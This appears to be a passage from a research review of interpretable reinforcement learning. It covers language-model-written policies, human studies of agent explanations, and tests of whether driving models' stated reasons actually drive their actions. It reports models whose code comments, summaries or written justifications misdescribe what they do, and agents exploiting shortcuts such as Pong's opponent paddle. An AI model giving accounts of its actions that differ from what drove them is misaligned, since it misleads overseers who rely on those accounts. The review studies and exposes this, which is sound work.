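The program tilts the spacecraft towards the pad, keeps it higher when it is far to the side, and brakes when it is falling too fast for its height. Suppose the spacecraft is upright, at a height of 0.5 and 0.2 to the right of the pad, and is not drifting or rotating. Turn is then 0.16. If it is falling at 0.6, lift is about zero, so the program fires the left engine to tilt it towards the pad. If it is falling at 0.8, lift is 0.33, so the program fires the main engine.

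Reading the formulas also shows that a spacecraft rising fast gets the same higher target as one falling just as fast, because the program squares the vertical speed. The −0.4 × vertical speed term in the lift formula partly makes up for this.

This program has 12 adjustable numbers, while the comparable PPO network has 269,829 parameters. But the program's readable structure came from its starting point. Hu and colleagues supplied the search with an initial program that already had the target tilt, the target height and the same order of decisions. The search changed most of the numbers and added the squared speed. Without that initial program, GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.67 in training, although the newer GPT-5-mini reached 1.01.

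### How inspection exposed a shortcut in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) provides the best example of what inspection can achieve. In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent's paddle always follows the ball, so an agent can do well by watching that paddle instead of the ball.

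Neural networks trained on screen images had learned this shortcut. They scored well, and importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence a decision, suggested sensible reasons for their moves. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible, the networks failed even to catch the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues used agents built around a concept bottleneck to find the problem. The bottleneck is a stage that reduces the screen to concepts people understand before the agent chooses an action. The first layer lists the objects and their positions, and the second calculates relations such as distance and speed with human-written functions. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and a decision tree then learns to imitate the network. Anyone inspecting such a policy can see whether a choice depends on the ball or on the opponent's paddle.

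The researchers report that they corrected the problem by removing the opponent's position from the distance calculations, so the agent had to learn to follow the ball. In their tests on nine Atari games, the readable trees with this kind of human guidance scored about as well as ordinary neural agents or better.

The concepts made it easier to see that hiding the opponent would be a useful test, though this test would have exposed the shortcut in any agent, even an unreadable one. They also made the repair possible, because a network that takes in pixels has no single input for the opponent's position that a designer could remove.

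This is good evidence for transparency, because inspection led to a correct diagnosis and a working repair. However, it supports using named concepts more than using language models, because people chose the concepts in these agents and no language model was involved.

### Names and comments that do not match the policy

Inspection can mislead when a feature's name doesn't describe what the feature measures. In SILVA, the tree's inputs come from a network that imitates code, and both the network and the code can be wrong, so a reader could understand every test in the tree and still predict the wrong action. For four of the eleven features in Boxing, the network's typical error is about 15% of the feature's range. In CartPole, Li and colleagues found that the features also differed from the true state, because the picture of the pole does not exactly match the simulated physics.

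GRAIL has a deeper version of this problem. Reward affects the definition of "left of a ladder" only through the rule that uses it, and that rule makes the player go right. Training therefore pushes the definition towards "anywhere that going right leads to reward". In some runs, "left of a ladder" was also true for ladders on other floors. "On a ladder" was most strongly true near the top of the screen, perhaps because reaching the top gives so much reward.

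Shindo and colleagues found that such errors usually occur when the penalty for departing from the language model's definition is too small. But they also found that agents in Kangaroo reached more goals as their definitions moved away from the language model's. Some of these changes are useful, as when "left of a flag" comes to include being uphill of it. A stricter penalty would keep the words closer to their ordinary meaning, but it could also lower returns.

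Programs that language models write have a similar problem with comments. In the Lunar Lander program, the comment beside the last test refers to the right engine, but the code fires the left one. The model's summary also mentions lower thresholds for action, but the thresholds rose from 0.05 in the starting program to 0.10 and 0.15. The summary may refer to an intermediate version.

The best Car Racing program has more serious errors. One comment describes a gradual increase in throttle on straights, but the program resets the throttle to zero at every step before adding 0.05, so on a straight it stays at 0.05 once the car is moving. Another comment describes reduced throttle in sharp turns, but the formula gives up to 0.5 there. The program also calculates maps of the grass and the kerbs but never uses them. The kerb map would be useless anyway, because the code searches for colour values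 that the image format does not contain.

These are the kind of comments that the students found particularly helpful. Their reports are therefore weak evidence that they understood the programs.

According to its opening description, the best poker program of Hennes and colleagues adapts a single "bravery" parameter to the opponent, but the code has no such parameter. It estimates the chance of winning and how often the opponent folds, then picks the action with the highest expected value. Hennes and colleagues describe the code correctly in their own analysis, so careful readers can work out what a program does despite a false description.

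The main reply to the objection is that a reader can check a program's comments against its code and see a faulty GRAIL definition on a heat map. But checking takes time and skill, and SILVA's image network can't be read this way and can only be tested on examples.

### Policies too long to follow

The best rock-paper-scissors program is about 340 lines long. It contains 32 methods of predicting the opponent's next throw. Each method's vote is weighted by the fifth power of its recent score, so a method with twice the score of another has 32 times the influence. To predict the program's throw in round 500, a reader would have to replay the previous 499 rounds and update all 32 scores each time. Each line of the code is clear, but in practice nobody could predict the program's moves without a computer.

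Hennes and colleagues reply that their programs consist of separate parts, each of which a person can understand. This works well for the poker program, whose formula for the value of a raise is roughly:

chance of a fold × pot + (1 − chance of a fold) × value if the opponent calls

Against an opponent who always folds, the second part disappears and a raise is worth the whole pot, whatever cards the program holds, so a reader can conclude that the program will bluff constantly. Against an opponent who never folds, only the second part remains, so the program should raise only with strong cards. A reader can therefore predict what a long program will do in important cases, even when nobody could follow all of it.

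Size alone is a poor measure of how easy a policy is to understand. The rock-paper-scissors program is far smaller than most neural networks, but its behaviour depends on a long history. A GRAIL definition has more parameters than the Lunar Lander program has numbers, but one picture can show all of it. A better measure would also count how much a reader has to remember and calculate to work out the next action.

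The papers on SILVA, GRAIL, MLES and Code-Space Response Oracles don't report such a measure for their policies. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* takes a more systematic approach, converting policies into programs to evaluate their interpretability. This common form lets researchers compare many policies without asking people to study each one. But a measure based on program length or running time can't detect a misleading name, because renaming a variable changes neither.

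### Readable policies without a language model

Researchers built readable policies before language models could write them. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a short program that behaved like it. The programs were readable, could drive more smoothly than the neural policies, and transferred more easily to new environments.

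*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) converts neural policies into decision-tree programs. People could explain and edit these programs, which matched the returns of the networks they imitated.

Rules can also describe part of a neural policy without replacing it. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) recorded 600 games played by trained networks and used a standard rule-learning algorithm to find patterns in the networks' choices. They kept only rules that were at least 90% accurate. One rule from Pac-Man was to avoid going north when there is a wall in that direction and no food.

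The researchers then rotated each rule to cover the other directions and made the agent obey it. If the reward rose, the network had probably learned something about one direction without applying it to the others. Between 8% and 16% of the rule sets revealed such a weakness in Pac-Man, compared with at most 4% of random rule sets. In the largest level, a combination of useful rules raised the average reward from 1,591 to 2,014, while training the network for twice as long left the average at 1,552.

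This method needs no language model, but people had to supply meaningful inputs, such as the direction of the nearest food, and specify that the four directions are equivalent. People also chose the concepts that the Pong agents used. A language model can do some of this work, as SILVA shows for features and GRAIL for definitions.

It is less clear that language models produce policies that are easier to understand than those found by other methods. Hu and colleagues considered a comparison with genetic programming, which evolves programs without a language model, but decided against it because it would have required designing a suitable programming language for each task. That is a fair argument that language models are more convenient, but it does not show whether their policies are easier to read. An informative test would start both searches from the same Lunar Lander program, remove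 all comments from the two resulting programs, and ask people to predict what each would do.

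## Studies of whether people can use an agent's rules and explanations

People who call a policy clear may still be unable to predict what the agent will do next. A stronger test is to give them a rule or an explanation and measure whether they get better at a task such as solving a maze or predicting a move. A few teams have run such tests, mostly with a few dozen participants. Some also asked participants what they liked, and their preferences often don't match how well they did.

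### From episodes to a rule

Three of these tests belong to Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck, the method behind the coloured mazes. In the version that Srivastava and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, it repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays some episodes with its current policy.
2. A language model compares the episodes that earned the most reward with those that earned the least, and writes a rule for earning more.
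3. The agent learns a new policy under the influence of that rule.

If the agent learns a table of values, a language model turns the rule into a prior over actions, and Hu and Sadigh's λ log p term adds that prior to the Q-learning update. If a language model chooses the actions, the researchers add the rule to its prompt.

The low-reward episodes are included to show the language model which details matter. Without them, it often wrote rules about irrelevant features. In a task about describing pictures of birds, one such rule was to include details of the bird's actions. This led to captions about territorial displays, which were irrelevant to the score.

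### A game with 120 equally good codes

In a game called SaySelect, a speaker can see which two of five balls are blue, and a listener has to pick those two. The speaker can send only numbers. All 120 one-to-one codes between numbers and balls work equally well, but people expect "3" to mean ball 3. Two ordinary Q-learners settle on an arbitrary code.

Srivastava and colleagues had Llama 2, an open language model, write new rules for the listener every 500 episodes. An early rule was to choose ball 4 after hearing 2, 3, 4 or 5, and a later one was to choose the same number as the speaker. As a control, they swapped the labels on the high-reward and low-reward episodes so that Llama 2 wrote corrupted rules. The table gives averages over five trials after 6,000 episodes. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the listener follows the code that people expect.

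| Rules written from | Reward | Similarity to the expected code |
|---|---|---|
| High-reward and low-reward episodes | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| High-reward episodes only | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Episodes with swapped labels | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Listeners given no rule learned the game quickly, but their codes resembled the expected one even less than those of listeners given corrupted rules. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that even corrupted language may push an agent towards human-like behaviour. A likely explanation is the prompt, in which the language model has to follow the rule with a completion of "Agent 1 selected 3. So I should select". The model may well repeat the number whatever the rule was. If so, some of the similarity comes from that tendency rather than from what the agent had learned.

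The researchers call this similarity "interpretability", but it measures only agreement with a convention. A neural network that nobody could read would score 1 if it happened to use the expected code. In another experiment, they fixed the speaker to a random code, and the method learned it faster than a listener that was always told to choose the speaker's number. One final rule paired 1 with ball 1, 2 with ball 4, 3 with ball 5, 4 with ball 2 and 5 with ball 3. Anyone who reads that rule can predict what a listener following it will do, yet the policy matches the expected code on only one number in five.

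### What the rules leave out

In the coloured mazes, the rules didn't help the agent learn its first maze any faster, but they did help when the researchers moved it to a new maze where the colours kept their meaning. There it learned faster than ordinary Q-learning, which wasn't given the colours. A linear learner that was given the colours is a fairer comparison. It improved quickly at first but took longer than the agent with rules to reach a good policy.

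When the meaning of red changed from south to west, the agent adapted faster than the other learners, and its final rules included the new meaning in every trial. The language model did worse on two-step patterns. Its rules captured "blue means north, then east" in 60% of trials and the new meaning of blue in 50%.

However, the rules cover only part of the agent's policy. When the researchers let the language model choose moves from the final rules, without the learned table of values, it solved none of the mazes within the time limit. Many cells have no colour, so a rule about red and blue does not apply to them. A person who had read only the rule could therefore predict the agent's moves on coloured cells at best, because the rest of the policy is still a table of numbers.

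In one robot task, rules drawn from experience overrode a language model's initial suggestion. A robot arm had to lift a heavy paper bag off a shelf. Molmo, a model that can read images, first recommended grasping the handles, where a heavy bag can tear. After comparing pictures of good and bad grasps, it wrote rules such as to grasp the middle of the bag. Over 20 runs, the agent with these rules earned a higher reward than one without language, one with corrupted rules and one that was always advised to use the handles. It also did better with a new bag in a new place. The rules affected only where the robot grasped the bag, because a separate, pretrained controller moved the arm.

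### Giving the rules to people

In their first study with people, Srivastava and colleagues asked 50 university students to solve a maze in as few steps as possible. The students could see only the cells they had visited and the walls they had bumped into. One group got no help. Another saw a picture of a different maze in which the colours had the same meaning, with an arrow in every cell showing the best move. The third group read a rule that the agent had learned in such a maze.

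Students with the rule needed fewer steps than the other two groups, and they rated their aid as more useful than the picture. The picture described the earlier agent more completely and would have let the students predict its every move. But most of its arrows were useless in the new maze, and the students had to work out for themselves that only the colours mattered. An explanation can therefore be more useful for doing an agent's job even if it is less useful for predicting what the agent will do.

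The study doesn't show that the rule had to be in words. A small legend with a down arrow next to a red square might have worked just as well. The students may have benefited because the language model had already selected the part that carries over to new mazes.

The second study used a task in which one agent describes an image of coloured shapes and another rebuilds it. Twenty crowdworkers took the place of the rebuilding agent. Each rebuilt five images from a language model's original descriptions and five from descriptions the model wrote after one round of learning rules. The original descriptions could be hard to follow. One began with "at least five dots" and switched between ways of giving their positions. The rules called for the exact coordinates, colour and shape of each item.

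People worked faster and more accurately with the rule-guided descriptions, but only 55% (11 of 20) preferred them. Another 10% found both kinds equally easy, and 35% preferred the originals because they left more freedom. Srivastava and colleagues note that this freedom is irrelevant to rebuilding the image correctly. The participants never saw the rules, so the study shows that the rules improved the model's instructions to people. It did not measure whether people understood the model.

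In the third study, 12 crowdworkers wrote descriptions of bird photographs, and an image generator drew a picture from each description. The score depended on how well the new picture matched the photograph in colour, species or background. Half of the participants received a rule that a model had learned for one of these scores. Their descriptions produced closer matches, and the improvement was statistically significant for colour and species but not for background. One person without a rule wrote that barbed wire is an uncomfortable stop for a bird. For the same photograph, a person with a rule listed the colours of the bird's chest, head, wings and beak.

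The sample is very small, with only six people using rules for three different scores. The rule "Describe the bird's coloration accurately" also more or less states what earns points, so the designers could have helped people just as much by telling them how the scoring worked. Still, the model had learned this from rewards and put it in a form that people could use at once.

All three studies measured success at a task, which is stronger evidence of usefulness than a rating, but none tested whether people could predict what the agent would do. Srivastava and colleagues warn that generated rules could create false trust where mistakes are dangerous, and recommend that people check the rules in those cases.

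### Rewarding an agent for clear rules

Tec, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning*, write a new set of rules for every decision. Their simulated tasks involve scarce resources. In one, the agent has a limited number of heat warnings for the summer and decides each day whether to use one. In two others, it decides which patient should give up a monitoring device when a new mother needs one. Each decision has five steps:

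1. GPT-4o-mini reads a description of the situation and writes five candidate rules.
2. A small network, which learns from reward, picks one of them.
3. The language model chooses an action based on that rule.
4. The language model writes an explanation of one to three sentences.
5. The language model judges the rule, and its verdict becomes part of the reward.

One rule, for example, is to issue a warning when the heat index is above 105 °F and at least three warnings remain. If the index is 107 °F and four warnings remain, a person following the rule would issue a warning.

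The judge answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the rule alone is enough to work out the best action, whether it contains enough detail about the current situation, and whether it fits the action taken. Each "yes" adds a third of a point. Unlike the objectives in the theory of priors, this directly rewards the learner for using clear rules.

An ablation suggests that the agent needs the judge's reward to keep its rules informative. When Tec and colleagues removed that reward in the heat-warning task, the agent did as well as before or slightly better, but the judge's scores on the first two questions fell sharply. The judge always answered "yes" to the third question, so that question couldn't distinguish good rules from bad ones. But the ablation measures clarity only by a language model's scores, the same standard that the agent had learned to satisfy.

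After 2,000 steps, the agent had higher returns than PPO on all three tasks. With 50 times as many steps, PPO overtook it on the two medical device tasks but not on heat warnings. The agent also did better when its network chose from rules than when it chose from free-form reasoning.

To find out whether people found the explanations better, Tec and colleagues carried out a survey. They give the number of participants as 40, and an appendix counts 21 valid responses about heat warnings and 20 about medical devices. Participants read about a situation and saw two explanations, one from the rule-based agent and one from a language model that reasoned step by step without rules. The survey asked:

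- whether the two explanations appeared the same or different;
- which one was better;
- whether either or both contained hallucinations, meaning false statements by the model.

Most people preferred the rule-based agent's explanations, and the margin was wider for medical devices. For one of the device tasks, people said the other agent's explanations contained hallucinations in 42.4% of their answers to the last question.

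However, the two agents could choose different actions, so a participant might have preferred an explanation because it justified a better decision. The actions differ in the sample case that Tec and colleagues print. One of five devices is free, and the instructions are to use a free device whenever there is one. Explanation B is for a decision to use it. Explanation A is for a decision to take a device away from a patient whose breathing rate is above the normal range, because the patient's pulse is steady and oxygen level is good. A participant who had read the instructions would choose B, however well A was written.

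The survey measured whether people liked the explanations and suspected errors, but their answers partly reflected the quality of the decisions. It didn't ask people to predict an action from a rule, although Tec and colleagues name this as one of their two aims. It also didn't include explanations from an agent trained without the judge's reward, so nobody knows whether that reward made a difference to people. Asking people to compare two explanations for the same action would be a better test.

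### Explanations that improved predictions

A language model can also explain an agent that uses no language. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, train a decision tree to imitate an agent's observed behavior. To explain an action, they take the tests that lead to it in the tree and have a language model turn them into a few sentences. The explanations describe the tree, so they can be wrong about the agent wherever the two differ.

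Their main test was a simulated rescue mission on a grid of 20 rooms. A medic treats victims, and an engineer clears the rubble that may hide them. The researchers wrote three policies for the agents. Agents following "Rescue" deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them, those following "Search" explore every room first, and those following "Fixed" take a set path and ignore everything else.

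Without the tree, GPT-4 tended to identify the agents' policy as Rescue, presumably because that is what people would expect of a rescue team. The researchers checked this with 20 situations in which the Search and Rescue policies would lead to the same move. When the agents were following the Search policy, GPT-4 identified it in none of the situations, even with a record of the agent's earlier moves. With the tests from the tree, it was right 90% of the time. For the Fixed policy, it was right 80% of the time with the tree and 5% with the record of moves. Knowledge of how a sensible agent would act makes a language model useful as a prior, but it can also lead the model to misidentify what an agent was actually doing.

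Zhang and colleagues recruited 29 people, mostly university students. In one part of the study, participants watched an agent, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. In the other part, they saw two explanations and rated which was more helpful. The study used four kinds of explanation: one based on the tree, one based on the record of moves, one that listed the tree's tests in stock phrases, and one written by a human expert.

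People predicted the next action significantly better with the tree-based explanation than with the record-based one, the stock phrases or no explanation. The paper reports odds ratios of about 14, 18 and 4 for these three comparisons, where a ratio of 4 means that the odds of a correct answer were four times as high. But the main text and the appendix match the ratios to the comparisons differently, so the size of each effect is uncertain. The researchers found no significant difference between the tree-based explanations and the expert's.

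Participants' preferences did not match how useful the explanations were for prediction. They showed no clear preference for the tree-based explanations over the record-based ones, although the record-based ones had helped them much less. They preferred the expert's explanations to the tree-based ones, although the two were about equally useful. In interviews, some participants admitted that a record-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still rated it as highly or higher, saying it could be true of some other agent.

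Participants also marked statements they thought were false, but their marks were not significantly related to which statements were actually false. This is a problem for the suggestion that people can catch a language model's errors by reading carefully, and it casts doubt on the hallucination question in Tec and colleagues' survey.

Prediction is an imperfect measure of understanding too. Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the agents' next moves. For the Fixed policy, GPT-4 predicted 65% of the moves correctly when it had seen the record of moves, because the agent went up and down in a regular pattern, but it never gave the right reason. With the tree, it recognised the strategy far more often but predicted only 40% of the moves correctly.

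### Hypotheses that experts liked

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a large language model to play *Diplomacy*, a board game about war and negotiation in which seven players make and break alliances. They looked for ways to describe how the model's behaviour changed during training, and used two methods to produce hypotheses such as "the agent issues more ultimatums over time".

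The researchers used two methods. In the first, language models summarised the games in stages and then proposed hypotheses from the summaries. The second used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a language model's internal activity into many separate features. A feature often responds to one theme, such as royal titles. The researchers ran the game transcripts through a different language model and looked for features that became more or less active as training went on. These features describe the text the agent wrote, not the agent's internal workings. A language model then grouped related features and described each group.

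Three developers of the game environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each came from. They answered yes or no to whether each hypothesis was helpful and whether it was clear enough to apply to new examples. Hypotheses from summaries were rated helpful 90% of the time, compared with 85% for those from groups of features and 63% for those from single features.

A second study tested whether the hypotheses were useful. Thirty-two people saw pairs of short game excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and decided which came later. They judged five pairs without a hypothesis and then the same pairs with one. Without a hypothesis, they were right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

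| Hypothesis | Source | Accuracy with the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Divides the map into spheres of influence | Features | 100% |
| Turns against Germany more often | Summaries | 89% |
| Plays the part of an emperor | Features | 83% |
| Uses foreign languages | Features | 20% |
| Takes more risks | Summaries | 22% |
| Has less trouble with its tools | Summaries | 0% |

People became more accurate with 7 of the 12 hypotheses from groups of features, but with only 1 of the 6 from summaries. The other five from summaries made people less accurate than they had been without help. Experts rated the hypotheses from summaries highest, but these were the least useful to people who tried to apply them.

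The comparison is somewhat unfair to the summaries, which describe patterns over whole games, such as a willingness to take risks. An excerpt of about 200 words may show no sign of these patterns or happen to show the opposite. Yan and colleagues expect longer excerpts to help. The study collected 277 answers for 18 hypotheses, with and without help, which leaves about eight assisted answers per hypothesis, so the results for single hypotheses are unreliable. The overall difference between the two kinds is large, however. The experts had also answered a different question, since a hypothesis can be worth exploring even if it doesn't help anybody date an excerpt.

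Yan and colleagues also tested whether the hypotheses could improve play. They added ten hypotheses from groups of features to the prompt of an untrained model playing France, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They describe ten games with the hypotheses and ten without, and report a p-value of 0.006, but their averages and spreads give that value only if there were 20 games of each kind. With ten of each, the p-value would be about 0.06, which is weak evidence. The test doesn't show whether people can use the hypotheses, because only a language model used them.

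### Checking a story against the record

When a language model uses tools such as a search engine, it leaves a log of everything it did, which is often far too long to read. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) turn such logs into short narratives for ordinary users. Their agents use tools to answer questions and were not trained to do this by reinforcement learning, but the problem of explaining them is the same.

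The system breaks the user's question into separate requirements. For each step in the log, it records whether the agent acted as though a requirement was settled and whether the log contains evidence that it was. If the agent moves on without evidence, the system labels the requirement "ungrounded". A language model then writes the narrative from these records instead of from the raw log.

Human evaluators compared these narratives, for 32 logs, with ones that a language model wrote directly from the log. They rated how faithful each narrative was to the log, whether it covered everything essential, how well it was written and how good it was overall. They gave a positive overall rating to 97% of the narratives based on reports, but to only 22% of the direct ones in the set that a language model also judged. The direct narratives were often reasonably complete, but the evaluators rejected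 nearly half of them as unfaithful.

In this study, the overall ratings correlated strongly with the ratings for faithfulness (0.85). This is probably because the evaluation included a check against the log, whereas Zhang and colleagues' participants had little to judge by except the explanation and a short clip of the agent. But nobody used the narratives to predict an agent's behaviour or to do a task, so the study shows that the narratives were accurate and well liked, but not that they would help users. A narrative can also match the log and still be wrong about why the agent acted as it did.

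The study also casts doubt on the use of language models as judges. A language model gave a positive overall rating to 83% of the direct narratives that people mostly disliked. It identified three of the 18 that people had rated negatively. It did much better when Vineis and colleagues gave it their report on each log and asked only about faithfulness, identifying 14 of the 16 narratives that people had found unfaithful. Tec and colleagues' judge had no such report to check against, and its assessment was part of the agent's reward.

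### Where preference and performance disagree

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers in this field often don't consult people, and usually ask only for opinions when they do. They say that ratings of confidence or understanding show what users think of an explanation but don't establish whether it works. The studies above mostly support this criticism.

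| Study | What people preferred | What helped them |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes | The rule over the picture | The rule |
| Rebuilding images | Rule-guided descriptions, by 55% to 35% | Rule-guided descriptions |
| Heat warnings and medical devices | The rule-based agent's explanations | Not tested |
| Rescue mission | The expert's explanations; no clear choice between tree and record | The tree and the expert about equally; the record much less |
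| Diplomacy | Hypotheses from summaries (experts) | Hypotheses from groups of features (other users) |
| Logs of tool use | Narratives based on reports | Not tested |

Participants' preferences matched their performance in the mazes, where students could find out within a few moves whether their aid worked, but not in the rescue mission, where people rated an explanation of an action without learning whether it was true. If feedback explains this difference, ratings will be least reliable for explanations of rare or complicated decisions, which users have little chance to check. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that feedback was the cause, but a researcher could test this by telling half of the participants after each prediction whether they were right.

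It takes little effort to measure both how well people predict an agent's behavior and how they rate its explanations. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) had each participant try two kinds of explanation for a team of rescue robots, then counted correct predictions and collected ratings.

People also bring their own expectations to an explanation. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 participants tried to identify a game-playing agent's goal. Some agents were trying to eat dots or survive, and others were trying to lose their lives. The researchers suspect that participants were reluctant to believe that an agent would try to lose. With SARFA, a method that highlights the parts of the screen that matter for a decision, participants consistently mistook one goal for another.

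GPT-4 made a similar mistake when it assumed that every rescue agent was rescuing. A language model that writes explanations probably shares many assumptions about sensible behaviour with the people who read them. If an agent has learned to do something strange, the model may give an ordinary reason for it, and the reader may see nothing wrong with that reason.

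## Tests of whether an agent's stated reasons drive its actions

Some agents write out their reasons before they act. A driving model may write "slow down for the pedestrian" and then output a path on which the car slows down. The model may have arrived at that path without using the sentence, since both come from the same camera images, but a passenger who reads the sentence will assume that the car slowed for the stated reason. To check whether the model used the sentence, researchers can change it and see whether the path changes too. Nobody has run this test on the justifications in ProPS.

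### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that explains

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves an agent's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the agent chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma2, a family of open language models from 2024, on a simple game. The model sees a set of buttons, each with a different average reward that it doesn't know, and has 50 presses to earn as much as it can. With ten buttons, the larger models tried about 65% of them when they reasoned before each press and only 25% when they didn't, so the reasoning affected which buttons they pressed.

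They then asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to follow a standard rule called UCB. The rule adds a bonus to each button's average reward, with a larger bonus for buttons pressed less often, and picks the button with the highest total. The model identified this button correctly in 87% of its calculations, but even a correct calculation usually failed to predict its next press. After a correct calculation, the model pressed the best button among those it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%), and the button its calculation favoured only 21% of the time.

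A model can work out the right action in its reasoning and then take a different one, which researchers call the gap between knowing and doing. Schmied and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning narrows this gap. However, they measured the gap in the largest model and trained the two smaller ones. After training, the smallest model tried more buttons and lost less reward, which is evidence that it played better, but not that its actions followed its reasoning more closely. Newer and larger models may also behave differently.

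### What the causal definition requires

The gap is easy to see because the reasoning and the action disagree. When they agree, researchers need a stricter test.

Foutter and colleagues describe a driving model that writes a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a manoeuvre such as "lane keeping" (z₃), and then outputs a path (a). The observation (o) consists of the camera image and the car's own motion. In a faithful model, each step depends only on the one before it:

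o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a

To test this, a researcher overwrites one step and lets the model continue from there. For the manoeuvre, the definition requires that

p(a | do(z₃ = z₃′), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z₃′)

Here "do" means that the researcher has replaced the manoeuvre the model wrote with another, z₃′. The left side is the probability of each path after the replacement. The right side contains only the new manoeuvre, so the image and the earlier text cannot affect the path. If the researcher changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car must turn right, even if the model had good reason to go straight.

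In Foutter and colleagues' main example, a fallen tree blocks the car's lane. The model writes that it will change lanes because the tree is in the way, the next lane is clear and the centre line is dashed. They say that if these reasons are faithful, the car should go straight once the tree is gone. But a car that steers entirely from the image would also go straight, whatever it had written. To tell the two cars apart, a researcher has to leave the tree in the image and overwrite the text with "keep to this lane". A car that acts on its text would then drive into the tree, while one that steers from the image would still change lanes.

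Hardly any useful driving model could fully meet this definition. The words "lane keeping" don't specify how sharply the road bends, so a car that steered by them alone would soon leave the road. Driving models compute the path from the image as well as the text. Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, and the useful measure is how far the path moves when the meaning of the text changes.

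### Why agreement is necessary but not sufficient

Overwriting text many times during training is expensive, so Foutter and colleagues use a simpler test. They check whether five pairs of steps are consistent with each other:

- the image and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

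Each check scores 1 or 0, and the product of the five is the overall score, so one failure makes it zero.

A faithful model provably always scores 1 if the checker makes no mistakes, because each step comes from the one before it and so can't contradict it. Inconsistency is therefore evidence against faithfulness. But a consistent model can still be unfaithful. Suppose one part of a network detects a tree and steers into the next lane, while another part detects the same tree and writes "change lanes because of the tree". The model would pass all five checks, but overwriting the sentence would have no effect on the steering.

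### Better driving without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues first examined Alpamayo, a family of NVIDIA driving models that write a sentence such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck" before producing each path. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the developers linked each training example to a specific driving decision and included only the factors that motivated that decision. This teaches a model to write about causes, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's sentences cause its actions.

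An annotator compared the explanations a driving model gave for 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers separately measured which version's path was closer to the one a human driver had taken. Reinforcement learning improved the car's sideways position most reliably where the annotator preferred the new explanation. But it often improved the path where both explanations misdescribed the scene, and sometimes where the old explanation was better.

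Better driving thus did not require better reasoning. The comparison can't show whether the text influenced the path, because nobody changed the text. Foutter and colleagues call the link between the two inconclusive.

### A reward for consistency

They then trained a driving model of their own to be more consistent. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to apply the five checks to 40,000 examples and trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to reproduce the results. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded the driving model for staying close to the human driver's path and for reasoning that Pinocchio classified as consistent.

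The table compares it with the model before reinforcement learning and with two other rewards. One used only the path, and the other also had a language model compare the reasoning with an expert's. All results come from about 20,000 scenes in Germany, while the training scenes came from the United States.

| Reward | Average path error (m) | All five checks passed | Path fits the justification |
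|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Path only | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Path and comparison with an expert | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Path and Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Foutter and colleagues describe this as an improvement in faithfulness of 4% and 18% over the other two rewards. These figures are differences in consistency, in percentage points. Accuracy fell only slightly, with a path error about 4% larger than with the path-only reward.

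All of these scores are behavioural proxies that rate what the model writes and does without testing whether the writing affects the driving. A model could raise its score by adjusting its text to suit a path it would have taken anyway. Gemini also supplied both the labels for Pinocchio's training and the final scores, so the driving model was trained to score well with an imitation of its evaluator. Gemini's ratings were reasonably reliable, matching the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of the examples they checked.

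The researchers also tried a reward closer to the causal definition, which judged the model's reasoning by swapping in reasoning from other examples. It raised consistency to only 43.9%, about the same as the path-only reward. Consistency measures agreement, so it can't show whether the reasoning had gained more influence over the path.

The last test used 66 street scenes to which Gemini had added a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist. Gemini then judged whether the text and the path were each appropriate responses to the hazard, and whether the path responded to it for the reason given in the text. The model trained with Pinocchio met this last standard in 7.6% of cases and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%, which is the basis for the claim that the Pinocchio model was 1.6 times as responsive.

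With 66 scenes, these percentages represent about five successes against three, too few to establish a difference. The Pinocchio model responded properly in its text in 18.2% of cases and in its path in 31.8%. If the two were unrelated, both would be right by chance in about 5.8% of cases, or roughly four scenes. The test is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning guided the response.

### Rewriting a driving model's reasons

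Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, directly tested how a driving model's written reasoning influences the path it produces. They edited the reasoning and had the model produce a new path from the same images. Because even an edit that keeps the meaning can slightly disturb a network, they also paraphrased each text as a control and subtracted the paraphrase's effect from the effect of the other edits.

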